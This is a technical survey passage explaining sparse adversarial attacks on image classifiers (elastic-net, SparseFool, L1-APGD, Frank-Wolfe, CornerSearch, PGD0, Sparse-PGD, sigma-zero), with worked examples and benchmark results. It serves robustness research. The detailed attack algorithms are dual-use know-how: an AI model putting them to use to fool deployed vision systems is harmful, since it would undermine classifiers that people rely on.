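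The same calculation on CIFAR-10 gives 0.28 for tanh and 0.63 for soft thresholding. The tanh version did respond somewhat to β there, with its L1 size falling from 13.62 to 11.51. A fair comparison would give the tanh version L1 weights of 0.1, 1 and above, but Chen and colleagues stopped at 0.01. The L1 penalty's corner at zero does make it hard for gradient descent to produce exact zeros, but their experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between the two versions comes from the corner and how much from the difference in penalty.

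Raising β too far increases the L1 size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 rule, the average L1 size fell to 5.15 at β = 0.005 and then rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05, which Chen and colleagues attributed to excessive shrinking. They used β = 0.001 for the main experiments.

### How small the perturbations are

Chen and colleagues mainly compared the elastic-net attack with the Carlini-Wagner attack. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked small convolutional networks from Carlini and Wagner's code, using 1,000 images from each dataset. For ImageNet, they attacked Inception-v3, a Google network from 2015, using 100 images with nine wrong classes as possible targets. In the average case, both attacks succeeded on 100% of the images tested from all three datasets.

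| Dataset | Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
| MNIST | Elastic-net, L1 rule | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | Elastic-net, L1 rule | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | Elastic-net, L1 rule | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

The gain is greatest on ImageNet, where the elastic-net attack needs less than a fifth of the L1 size. But the L2 size more than doubles, and the largest single change grows nearly tenfold, from about 8 to about 75 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Chen and colleagues still describe the altered ImageNet pictures as visually indistinguishable from the originals, and conclude that L2 and L∞ are not enough to assess how robust a network is.

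The elastic-net attack should be expected to reach a lower L1 size than an attack built to minimise L2. Chen and colleagues also compare it with an iterated gradient attack that they label L1. On ImageNet the gradient attack succeeded only 77% of the time, with an average L1 size of 526.4. The elastic-net attack's average was 87% lower, even under the less favourable elastic-net rule. But the gradient attack is a weak baseline, because it moves every entry in proportion to its gradient, which is the best direction for L2 but not for L1, and uses the L1 norm only to set the step length. On CIFAR-10 its "L1" version ended with a slightly larger L1 size than its "L2" version, 17.53 against 17.12.

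Chen and colleagues say that a larger β encourages sparsity, and they cite the rise in L2 and L∞ as a sign of it, but none of their 14 tables reports how many pixels or entries the attack changed. The published norms give a lower bound on this number. A perturbation that changes n entries has an L1 norm of at most √n times its L2 norm, so n must be at least (L1/L2)². The ImageNet averages therefore imply that at least one Carlini-Wagner perturbation changed about 108,000 entries or more. For the elastic-net attack, the corresponding lower bound is only about 650 entries, less than half a percent of the picture.

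The low figure is consistent with a very sparse perturbation but doesn't establish one, since several thousand tiny changes alongside a few hundred large ones would produce much the same norms. The experiments show that the perturbation has a small L1 norm, but not how few pixels need to change to fool Inception-v3.

The size of the perturbation also depends heavily on the target class. On ImageNet, the average L1 size was 22.1 for the easiest of the nine wrong classes and 100 for the hardest. Anyone who uses this size to measure how firmly a picture supports its correct label therefore has to specify the wrong label.

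### Transfer to a distilled network

Defensive distillation, a well-known defence in 2017, retrains a network on the class probabilities that an earlier copy produced, softened by a temperature setting. The elastic-net and Carlini-Wagner attacks both succeeded almost every time when run directly against distilled networks, at every temperature from 1 to 100.

Chen and colleagues then tested transfer on MNIST by computing altered images on an ordinary network and showing them to a distilled one, with temperature 100. With κ = 0, about 1% or fewer of the images fooled the second network. An image that only just crosses one network's decision boundary often does not cross another's, and raising κ pushes the image further past the first boundary. The elastic-net attack's success rate reached 98.6% at κ = 50, while the Carlini-Wagner attack's peaked at 87.4% at κ = 40. Against the hardest target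 digit, the best rates were 87% for the elastic-net attack and 30.5% for Carlini-Wagner.

Part of that advantage could come from larger perturbations, since the elastic-net perturbations at κ = 50 are larger than the Carlini-Wagner perturbations at κ = 40 in every norm. But with both attacks at κ = 40, the elastic-net attack transferred 95.2% of the time, compared with 87.4% for Carlini-Wagner, and its successful perturbations were smaller in both L1 (52.3 against 61.3) and L2 (4.81 against 4.98). So it seems to transfer better for its perturbation size, at least at high confidence. At κ = 20 it transferred less often (37.0% against 44.4%), though its perturbations were smaller.

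Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to soft thresholding, which they call a more robust version of the Carlini-Wagner step, but they do not test this explanation. The result also comes from only one pair of closely related networks, and the changes to the images are large. The average L1 size at κ = 50 is 66, which equals the change from turning 66 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white.

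### A small experiment with adversarial training

In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether L1 examples add anything to training. They attacked each of 1,000 MNIST training digits towards all nine wrong labels, added the resulting 9,000 images to the training set with their correct labels, and retrained the network. They did this with elastic-net examples, with Carlini-Wagner examples and with both sets together. The table gives the average perturbation each attack needed after retraining, measured in the norm that attack is meant to keep small.

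| Examples added to training | L1 size, elastic-net attack | L2 size, Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.11 | 1.972 |
| Elastic-net | 17.04 | 2.468 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 15.49 | 2.470 |
| Both | 16.83 | 2.513 |

Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the training slightly increased the distortion they needed. Training on elastic-net examples raised the L1 distortion by 21%, about twice as much as training on Carlini-Wagner examples did, and the two raised the L2 distortion by almost the same amount. Chen and colleagues conclude that L1 examples complement adversarial training. The evidence for combining the two sets is weak, because the combination did slightly worse than elastic-net examples alone against the elastic-net attack, and only 2% better than either set alone against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

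This was also a mild form of adversarial training. The added images were computed once, against the original network, and the retrained network never faced attacks aimed at its own weaknesses. Sharma and Chen soon tested the elastic-net attack on a harder target, an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained against new L∞ attacks throughout training. Chen and colleagues also list a use of the algorithm outside security, in a method that generates contrastive explanations of a classifier's answers.

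## Attacks that project onto a boundary or an L1 budget

The elastic-net attack includes the L1 norm in its objective, which requires a search for the right constant. SparseFool searches for the smallest L1 change that reaches the decision boundary, while L1-APGD searches within a fixed L1 budget for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Both solve a small problem exactly at every iteration, and the box constraint is the hard part of that problem.

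### SparseFool

Modas and colleagues started from DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and moves the image to the nearest point on the approximate boundary. With distance measured in L1, this is the unconstrained attack described earlier, which mostly failed once the pixel values were clipped. Clipping at every iteration did not help either. Their attack, SparseFool, therefore includes the allowed range of pixel values as a constraint in the linear problem.

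The method relies on the boundary of a trained network curving only slightly near a typical image, so that a plane can stand in for it. Each iteration has four steps:

1. It runs the ordinary L2 version of DeepFool from the current image. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its result, x_B, lies very close to the boundary.
2. At x_B, it computes the gradient of the new class's logit minus the old one's. This vector, w, is perpendicular to the boundary there, and the plane through x_B perpendicular to w replaces the boundary.
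3. It moves the current image to the plane one entry at a time. It takes the entry with the largest absolute weight in w, changes it by the amount that would reach the plane, and clips it to the box. If the image still falls short, that entry has reached its limit, and the entry with the next largest weight takes over.
4. It checks the classifier's answer. If the label is still the same, the new image becomes the current one and the method returns to step 1.

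Step 3 gives the L1 solution already found, (0.10, 0.20, 0), for the earlier image with values 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, where a score with weights (4, 3, 1) must fall by 1. Step 3 therefore solves the linear problem exactly, and any error comes from approximating the boundary with a plane.

A sparse perturbation moves a few entries a long way, which can take the image out of the region where the plane accurately approximates the boundary. The image then reaches the plane without changing label, and the method needs another iteration. Each iteration measures L1 size from the current image, not the original, so it does not favour moving an entry back towards its original value or changing entries that have already changed. The total perturbation after several iterations is therefore not generally the smallest one, even though each iteration solves its own linear problem.

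DeepFool's choice of wrong class can also increase the L1 size of the change, because it targets the class whose boundary is nearest in L2. In the earlier example of two rivals with weights (4, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3), the L2 distances are 0.25 and 0.19, so DeepFool picks the second. Reaching it requires an L1 change of 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the first.

SparseFool has one parameter, λ (unrelated to the earlier penalty weight λ), which sets how far past the boundary to aim. The plane in step 3 passes through a point λ times as far from the current image as x_B, with λ at least 1. In the three-entry example, λ = 2 requires the score to fall by 2, and the solution becomes (0.10, 0.50, 0.10), which changes every entry. In tests on Inception-v3, Modas and colleagues found that values of λ near 1 gave sparser perturbations but took more iterations and failed more often. Larger values could succeed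 in a single iteration but changed more pixels.

### How fast and how sparse SparseFool is

Modas and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with λ = 3, and 4,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the median share of pixels changed and the average time on a GTX Titan X graphics card.

| Dataset | Network | Success rate | Pixels changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 100% | 1.07% | 0.34 |
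| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100% | 1.27% | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 100% | 0.18% | 5.09 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 100% | 0.23% | 8.07 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 100% | 0.29% | 10.07 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 100% | 0.14% | 4.94 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the medians there are 11 and 13 pixels. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, 0.18% is about 90 pixels. As a control, Modas and colleagues set randomly chosen entries to 0 or 255, matching the number SparseFool typically changed in each colour channel. This fooled the four ImageNet networks on only 9.6% to 18.2% of images, so SparseFool's success depends on which entries it changes and how, not just on how many.

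On CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues' saliency attack changed 23 and 40 pixels on the same two networks and took 6 to 9 seconds per image. Modas and colleagues also ran Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack on a sample of 100 images, allowing it one pixel, then two, and so on until it succeeded. It typically needed one or two pixels, but took 103 seconds per image on VGG-19 and 167 on ResNet-18. SparseFool was about 270 times faster but changed six to seven times as many pixels. Modas and colleagues attribute the difference to solving a linearised L1 problem in place of the L0 one, and say that their solution is often suboptimal. SparseFool's 11 pixels may therefore not be the ones the classifier depends on, since changing two pixels, possibly different ones, would often have been enough. The one-pixel attack, which uses an evolutionary search, does not always find the minimum either. On MNIST,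 it changed about 74 of the 784 pixels, while SparseFool changed 13.

Modas and colleagues also limited how far each entry could move from its original value. On 100 ImageNet images, SparseFool succeeded every time at every limit, and raising the limit above about 25, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, barely affected the number of pixels changed. The attack therefore seldom needs the full brightness range, and Shirian and colleagues later found much the same for attacks with an L1 budget.

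### L1-APGD and the exact projection

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the image in a direction that raises the loss, then projects it, replacing it with the nearest allowed image. For an attack with an L1 budget ε, the allowed images are those in both the box and the L1 ball of radius ε around the original. Earlier L1 versions of PGD projected onto the ball and then clipped to the box. This always produces an allowed image, but often not the nearest one, and it can leave part of the budget unused.

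The three-entry image shows how. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and a gradient step proposes to lower the entries by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Entry | Proposed reduction | Room | After projection onto the ball | After clipping | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.8 | | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

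Projection onto the ball is soft thresholding, with a threshold of 0.2 in this case. This leaves the first entry with a reduction of 0.2, but the box allows only 0.1. Clipping discards the rest, so a third of the budget goes unused and the score falls by 0.7, too little to change the label. The exact projection accounts for how far each entry can move within the box when it computes the threshold. This lowers the threshold to 0.1, so the second entry keeps a reduction of 0.2 and the score falls by the required 1.

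Further steps do not recover the lost budget. If the attack adds the same gradient step to the clipped perturbation, the proposed reductions become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Projection onto the ball subtracts 0.3 from each, stopping at zero, which leaves 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Clipping then cuts the first entry again, and the attack returns to the perturbation it had before the step.

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein derive the exact projection. Let u be the image after the gradient step, and let γᵢ be the room that entry i has in the direction of its proposed change. The projected change to that entry keeps its direction and has size

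max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − τ, γᵢ)).

The threshold τ is 0 if the proposed changes, after each is clipped to its allowed range, have a total size of ε or less. Otherwise, τ is the value that makes the total size of the projected changes exactly ε. This total falls piecewise linearly as τ rises, and its slope changes at no more than 2d values of τ, where d is the number of entries. The algorithm sorts these values and works through them until the total reaches ε. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows as d log d, the same rate as for projection onto the L1 ball alone.

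Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection never has a smaller L1 norm than the clipped one. When they simulated steps on random images, the gap was largest for steps that changed fewer than 50 entries. For those steps, the clipped projection landed far inside the L1 ball, while the exact one stayed on its surface.

### Choosing how many entries to move

The steepest step described earlier changes only about 25 entries of a CIFAR-10 image at a budget of 12. Steps that sparse would make slow progress in an attack of 100 iterations, so L1-APGD starts with much denser ones. Each step moves the t entries with the steepest gradients by equal amounts that add up to a step size η. At the start, t is a fifth of all entries and η is the whole budget. On CIFAR-10, the first step therefore moves 614 entries by about 0.02 each.

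After every 4% of the iterations, the attack adjusts both numbers, using the image with the highest loss so far:

- It sets t to the number of entries changed in that image, divided by 1.5.
- If t has fallen by more than 5% since the previous adjustment, it resets η to the full budget and restarts from that image. Otherwise it divides η by 1.5, but never takes it below a tenth of the budget.

For example, if the best image so far has 600 changed entries, the next steps move 400. If a later best image has only 300, the steps after it move 200. As long as t keeps falling, the search is still reaching sparser parts of the allowed set, and large steps help it explore them. Once t levels off, smaller steps refine the solution. These rules don't require t to end near the theoretical 25, but Croce and Hein found that it averaged roughly that by the last iterations, with some variation between classifiers.

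They also describe a stronger variant, which uses three times the budget for the first 30% of its iterations, twice the budget for the next 30% and the budget itself for the remaining 40%. Each time the budget shrinks, the attack projects the current image onto the smaller set. The images with the highest loss tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, which may take many iterations to find from inside that set. Those images lie in the interior of a larger ball, where a search can approach them from any side.

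### L1-APGD against earlier attacks

Croce and Hein compared the stronger variant with five earlier white-box attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers, all trained with some defence. Each attack had an L1 budget of 12 and ran for 100 iterations, except the elastic-net attack, which ran for 900 because it also searches over c. L1-APGD left the lowest accuracy on 11 of the 12 classifiers. The table shows the accuracy left on two of the 12, and the time each attack took for 1,000 images on a smaller network.

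| Attack | ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks | DenseNet-121 with obscured gradients | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.5% | 79.4% | |
| Elastic-net | 40.3% | 44.9% | 105 |
| ALMA | 46.4% | 74.5% | 25 |
| SLIDE | 35.1% | 33.3% | 25 |
| B&B | 36.8% | 72.6% | 149 |
| FAB | 39.9% | 78.9% | 32 |
| L1-APGD | 30.2% | 41.4% | 27 |

The elastic-net attack, ALMA, B&B and FAB all look for the smallest perturbation, so a test at one fixed budget puts them at some disadvantage. SLIDE is the most similar to L1-APGD, since it is also a form of PGD with a fixed budget. It clips after projecting and always moves 1% of the entries. Croce and Hein tried five percentages for SLIDE. The best one varied between classifiers, and L1-APGD still beat the best of the five on 11 of 12 classifiers. Replacing SLIDE's projection with the exact one improved it slightly, so the adaptive step probably accounts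 for more of L1-APGD's lead than the projection does.

With more computation, L1-APGD's lead over B&B, its best rival, nearly disappears. On the same ResNet-50, accuracy was 27.5% after ten restarts of B&B and 27.0% after ten runs of L1-APGD, five with each of two loss functions. But B&B is much slower on large images. Running 100 iterations on 1,000 ImageNet pictures took 3,612 seconds with B&B and 254 with L1-APGD.

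L1-APGD can fail when a defence makes a network's gradients misleading, as the DenseNet-121 column shows. Every attack in the table relies on gradients. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs, cut DenseNet-121's accuracy to 20.2% with 5,000 queries per image, less than half the accuracy that remained after L1-APGD. Croce and Hein therefore included it in their standard test, L1-AutoAttack, along with FAB and two versions of L1-APGD.

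### Frank-Wolfe steps

The Frank-Wolfe method avoids projection. At each iteration it finds the point v in the allowed set where the linear approximation of the loss is most favourable to the attacker. It then replaces the current perturbation δ with (1 − s)δ + sv, where s is between 0 and 1. Because the set is convex, this weighted average never leaves it. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that PGD's repeated projections push images towards the edge of the allowed set, and that Frank-Wolfe steps produce smaller distortions. On the plain L1 ball, v is always a corner, with the whole budget on the entry that has the steepest gradient. An attack that starts from zero perturbation therefore changes at most k entries in k steps. This sparsity is one reason that *SAIF* (2022), a sparse attack, uses the method.

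With the box included, the solution to the subproblem is the one described earlier, which moves entries to their limits one at a time, steepest gradient first, until the budget runs out. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) and *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) used Frank-Wolfe for their L1 attacks because projecting onto the ball and box together looked complicated. Croce and Hein's sorting algorithm later removed most of that difficulty.

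Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) tested the plain-ball version in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 with 94.37% accuracy, ten Frank-Wolfe steps changed 2.78 entries on average and lowered accuracy to 92.08%. Ten steps of PGD changed 2,957 entries, lowered accuracy only to 94.19% and took about 100 times as long. But the budget was 64/255, or about 0.25, roughly a fiftieth of the usual 12, and the PGD baseline had almost no effect at any of the budgets tested. The experiment shows how sparse Frank-Wolfe perturbations are, but it is weak evidence about which method is stronger at the budgets used in robustness tests. Korotkova and Katrutsa also tried more elaborate variants, which did no better overall, and suggest that extreme sparsity may limit them.

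### What each attack returns, and which are still in use

SparseFool stops once the label changes, so the size of its perturbation is an upper limit on the image's distance from the boundary. L1-APGD and the Frank-Wolfe attacks keep raising the loss after the label has changed. If an L1 change of 3 would flip an image's label and the budget is 12, L1-APGD will usually change the image by much more than 3, and some of the entries it changes will have nothing to do with the flip. This makes it harder to tell from its perturbations which pixels mattered, but the attack is a better test of whether a classifier withstands a given budget. If L1-APGD fails, an adversarial example may still exist within the budget. SparseFool's typical failure is to produce a larger perturbation than necessary.

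A budget attack can also estimate the smallest perturbation if you run it at several budgets. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) did this with L1-APGD and compared it with other attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each attack by how close it came, over all budgets, to the best result that any attack in the benchmark achieved. On ImageNet, L1-APGD scored highest, at 98%, but took three times as long as PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack that scored 97.3%. On CIFAR-10, PDPGD scored higher, with 93.2% to L1-APGD's 90.9%. The elastic-net attack scored 90.7% on ImageNet and 70% on CIFAR-10.

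An attack's software implementation can affect its score more than its algorithm does. In one widely used library, L1-APGD scored only about 26% on CIFAR-10 because the default five random restarts used up the allowance before the search reached small budgets.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, removed the need for separate runs. Their version of L1-APGD keeps the exact projection and the adaptive number of entries but changes the budget during the attack. It starts from the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, then shrinks the budget after a success and enlarges it after a failure. They then built a set of attacks for measuring L1 robustness by repeatedly adding the attack that improved the results most relative to the computation it required. In the largest set, this version of L1-APGD received 9,000 of the 12,000 passes allowed per image. The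 set matched or beat L1-AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers held back for testing. The candidate attacks did not include SparseFool or a Frank-Wolfe attack.

L1-APGD is still a standard tool for measuring L1 robustness in 2026. Frank-Wolfe is now used mainly in research on attack methods. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026), for example, uses an adaptive version of Frank-Wolfe for norms between L1 and L2, and L1-APGD for L1 itself. SparseFool is now mostly a baseline for newer sparse attacks, as in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which tests whether perturbations computed on one ImageNet network also fool others.

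*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* argues that SparseFool, L1-APGD and the elastic-net attack are poorly suited to a limit on the number of changed pixels, because all three choose pixels using a linear approximation that can fail when those pixels change by large amounts.

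## Counting pixels directly, and how sparse L1 attacks are

The elastic-net attack, SparseFool and L1-APGD keep the total size of the changes small, which usually also keeps the number of changed pixels low. L0 attacks limit or minimise that number directly. They show how few changes are enough to fool the classifier, so their results can be used to judge how sparse the L1 attacks are.

### Combining the best single-pixel changes

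CornerSearch, Croce and Hein's 2019 black-box attack, begins with the trial described earlier, setting each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours. If any of these changes alters the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, for each wrong class, it ranks the single-pixel changes by that class's logit minus the current class's logit. It also makes an untargeted ranking, using the logit of whichever wrong class scores highest.

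CornerSearch then combines changes at random from the top N of a ranking, with N = 100. It draws the change ranked i with probability

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1)/N²,

which is 1.99% for the top change and 0.01% for the hundredth. It tries 1,000 combinations of two changes from each ranking, then 1,000 of three, and so on up to a limit, until one of them changes the label. The obvious alternative is to add the best remaining change each time and test every pixel again. This would be very slow, and a poor early choice would stay in every later image. The random combinations don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can test them in large batches.

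CornerSearch assumes that changes which work well together also have some effect on their own. This assumption fails for the unit described earlier, which responds only when both of its inputs rise. Neither input would rank near the top, so CornerSearch would probably never test the pair.

Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with SparseFool on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 89 images from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The table gives the success rate and the median number of changed pixels.

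| Dataset | SparseFool, success | SparseFool, pixels | CornerSearch, success | CornerSearch, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 12 | 97.4% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 12 | 99.6% | 2 |
| ImageNet, nine classes | 100% | 101 | 93.3% | 50 |

On CIFAR-10, the L1 attack typically changes six times as many pixels as necessary. CornerSearch failed on some images because it was limited to changing 50 pixels on the small datasets and 1,000 on ImageNet. It was also about 55 times slower than SparseFool on the ImageNet pictures.

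The gap looks even wider when each attack can change at most 10 pixels. On another CIFAR-10 network, which was 88.4% accurate without an attack, SparseFool reduced accuracy to 57.0% and CornerSearch reduced it to 2.2%.

### Projecting onto a pixel count

Croce and Hein also adapted projected gradient descent to a limit of k changed pixels. Each iteration of their attack, PGD₀, takes a gradient step and then finds the nearest valid image that differs from the original in at most k pixels. For each pixel i, let xᵢ be the original colour, yᵢ the proposed one and zᵢ the proposed one clipped to the box. The attack computes

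φᵢ = ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖₂² − ‖yᵢ − zᵢ‖₂²,

which is how much nearer the result comes to the proposed image if pixel i may change. It keeps the clipped changes in the k pixels with the largest φ and restores all the others.

In the earlier grey-scale example, the values were 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and the proposed step would lower them by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The first can fall by only 0.1, so its φ is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. The other two have φ values of 0.09 and 0.01. With k = 1, the attack keeps only the second change, at its full size of 0.3. Repeating the step lowers the second value to 0. With weights of (4, 3, 1), the score falls by 1.5 in total, more than the 1 needed to flip the label, so PGD₀ finds the one-entry solution that minimising L1 misses.

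PGD₀ left 7.0% accuracy on the network where CornerSearch left 2.2%. It did less well on the larger ImageNet pictures, where changing 100 pixels succeeded on 39.3% of images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch. One weakness of PGD₀ is that it restores every unselected pixel after each step. A new pixel therefore has only one step to overtake pixels whose changes have built up over many, so pixels chosen early tend to stay selected.

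### Separating where from how much

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, avoid this by storing the location and the size of the change separately. They write the perturbation as

δ = p ⊙ m,

where p holds a change for every entry, m holds a 1 or a 0 for every pixel, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. At most k pixels have a 1. A pixel with a 0 keeps its original colour, but its stored change in p remains available for later.

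The sizes have no limit except the box, so the attack updates them with the iterated gradient-sign method:

p ← clip(p + α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to p)).

The mask m is harder, because a search can't move gradually from 0 to 1. Sparse-PGD therefore gives each pixel a continuous score m̃, and updates all the scores by gradient ascent:

m̃ ← m̃ + β · g/‖g‖₂.

It then sets m to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores. To compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, it treats the choice of the top k as if it were a sigmoid, a smooth function of the score. A pixel outside the mask therefore gains score whenever its stored change points in a direction that would raise the loss.

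Zhong and Liu use two versions of the update for p. One changes only the pixels inside the mask, which refines the current choice. The other multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid of the score instead of by m. Because the sigmoid is always positive and the update uses only signs, this version updates every pixel as if it were switched on. If the attack fails and the mask stays the same for three consecutive iterations, it draws new random scores. The two versions succeed on different images, and together with a black-box attack they make up sparse-AutoAttack, the standard test mentioned earlier.

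### A smooth count and a hard threshold

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, look for the smallest number of changed entries instead of fixing it in advance. They replace the count with

Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ),

with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to this sum, a change of 0.03 contributes 0.47 and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. Unlike the true count, the sum falls as a change shrinks.

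The attack divides this sum by the number of entries, adds a loss, and minimises the total. The loss is 1 plus the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class while the classifier is right, and 0 once it is wrong. The divided sum is always below 1, so any image that fools the classifier has a lower total than any image that doesn't. The attack therefore doesn't need the constant c that the elastic-net attack has to search for.

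Each iteration does the following:

1. It computes the gradient and divides it by its largest absolute value.
2. It takes a step of size η, which starts at 1 and shrinks during the run, and clips the result to the box.
3. It sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. This threshold starts at 0.3.
4. It raises τ by 0.01η if the image now fools the classifier, and lowers it by the same amount if not.

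On the three-entry image, the gradient (4, 3, 1) becomes (1, 0.75, 0.25). The box constraint cuts the first reduction to 0.1 and the second to 0.5, and the threshold then removes the first and third. The result, (0, 0.5, 0), changes one entry and is already enough to flip the label. Soft thresholding would also have shrunk the second change by 0.3, to 0.2, which is too small to flip the label.

Most of the sparsity comes from the threshold. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 entries. Without the threshold and its adjustment, but with everything else in place, it changed 3,070, most of them very slightly. With the threshold fixed at its starting value, it again changed 32. An objective that rewards sparsity can therefore produce a perturbation that changes nearly the whole image if the algorithm has no step that sets changes to exactly zero.

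### How many entries the elastic-net attack changes

Chen and colleagues did not report how many entries their elastic-net attack changes, but Cinà and colleagues measured this when they compared the attack with σ-zero. They gave each attack up to 1,000 iterations and let it change each colour value separately. The table gives the median number of changed entries.

| Network | Elastic-net | σ-zero |
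|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 49 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 90 | 11 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 460 | 5 |

The elastic-net perturbation is sparse in that its 460 entries are only 0.3% of an ImageNet picture, but it changes 92 times as many entries as it needs to. The medians make both attacks look sparser than they are, because a picture that the network misclassifies without any attack counts as a perturbation of size zero. ResNet-18 misclassifies about 23% of ImageNet pictures, so a median of 5 means that changing 5 entries or fewer is enough to cause an error in roughly a third of the pictures it gets right.

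Cinà and colleagues also ran SparseFool, but their results are hard to believe. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, it succeeded on only 56% of images and changed a median of 3,072 entries, which is every entry in the image. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, SparseFool had succeeded on 100% of images with 11 to 13 pixels in tests by Modas and colleagues and by Croce and Hein. Adversarial training could explain some of this difference, but σ-zero's median on an adversarially trained network was only 11. A fault in the software or its settings seems more likely, so Croce and Hein's comparison is the better guide to SparseFool.

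The table compares several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network. It gives the share of images misclassified after at most 24 or 50 changed entries, including the 10.3% that the network misclassifies without any attack.

| Attack | 24 entries | 50 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net | 16.3% | 30.4% |
| PGD₀ | 38.2% | 59.7% |
| Sparse-PGD, updating p inside the mask | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, updating p everywhere | 66.3% | 91.1% |
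| σ-zero | 77.1% | 95.3% |

The elastic-net attack's last place is unsurprising, because it wasn't designed to meet a limit on the number of changed pixels. But its result means that failing to find a sparse perturbation with an L1 attack is poor evidence that none exists. An L1 limit also doesn't guarantee sparsity. Zhong and Liu cite an experiment in which L1-AutoAttack fooled networks by finding non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE, a sparser L1 attack, had missed.

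### Two measures that ignore tiny changes

A count of changed pixels ignores the size of each change, so an L1 attack that makes a few large changes and thousands of tiny ones will score poorly on sparsity, even if the tiny ones have no effect. The Gini index and the Hoyer measure instead describe how unequal the changes are. Both are 0 when all entries change equally and rise as the changes concentrate in fewer entries.

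For the Gini index, economists' standard measure of inequality in incomes, you sort the absolute changes from smallest to largest, c₁ to c_N, and compute

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (cₖ/‖c‖₁) · (N − k + ½)/N.

The Hoyer measure compares the L1 and L2 norms:

Hoyer = (√N − ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂)/(√N − 1).

The table applies them to four perturbations of an image with four entries. All four have an L1 norm of 1.

| Absolute changes | L0 | Gini | Hoyer |
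|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The perturbation in the second row is as dense as possible by L0, but by Gini and Hoyer it is nearly as sparse as a single change, and sparser than the two equal changes in the third row. The highest possible Gini value is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.75 here but almost exactly 1 for a photograph. Doubling every change doesn't affect any of the three measures, so none of them shows how large a perturbation is.

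The Hoyer measure uses the same ratio of norms that gave a lower bound on the number of entries changed by Chen and colleagues' perturbations. At Inception-v3's usual image size of 299 by 299 pixels, their ImageNet averages give a Hoyer value of about 0.95 for the elastic-net attack and 0.36 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. By this measure, the L1 penalty makes the perturbations much sparser, even though the elastic-net attack changes far more entries than necessary.

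### Sparsity between L1 and L2

The norm (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) is L1 when p is 1 and L2 when p is 2, and p can take any value in between. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured how the shape of a perturbation depends on p. A linear score suggests what to expect. Without the box, the best perturbation changes each entry in proportion to |wᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). With the weights (4, 3, 1) from the earlier examples, this gives:

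| p | Changes relative to the first entry | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.56, 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 1.3 | 1, 0.38, 0.01 | 0.59 |
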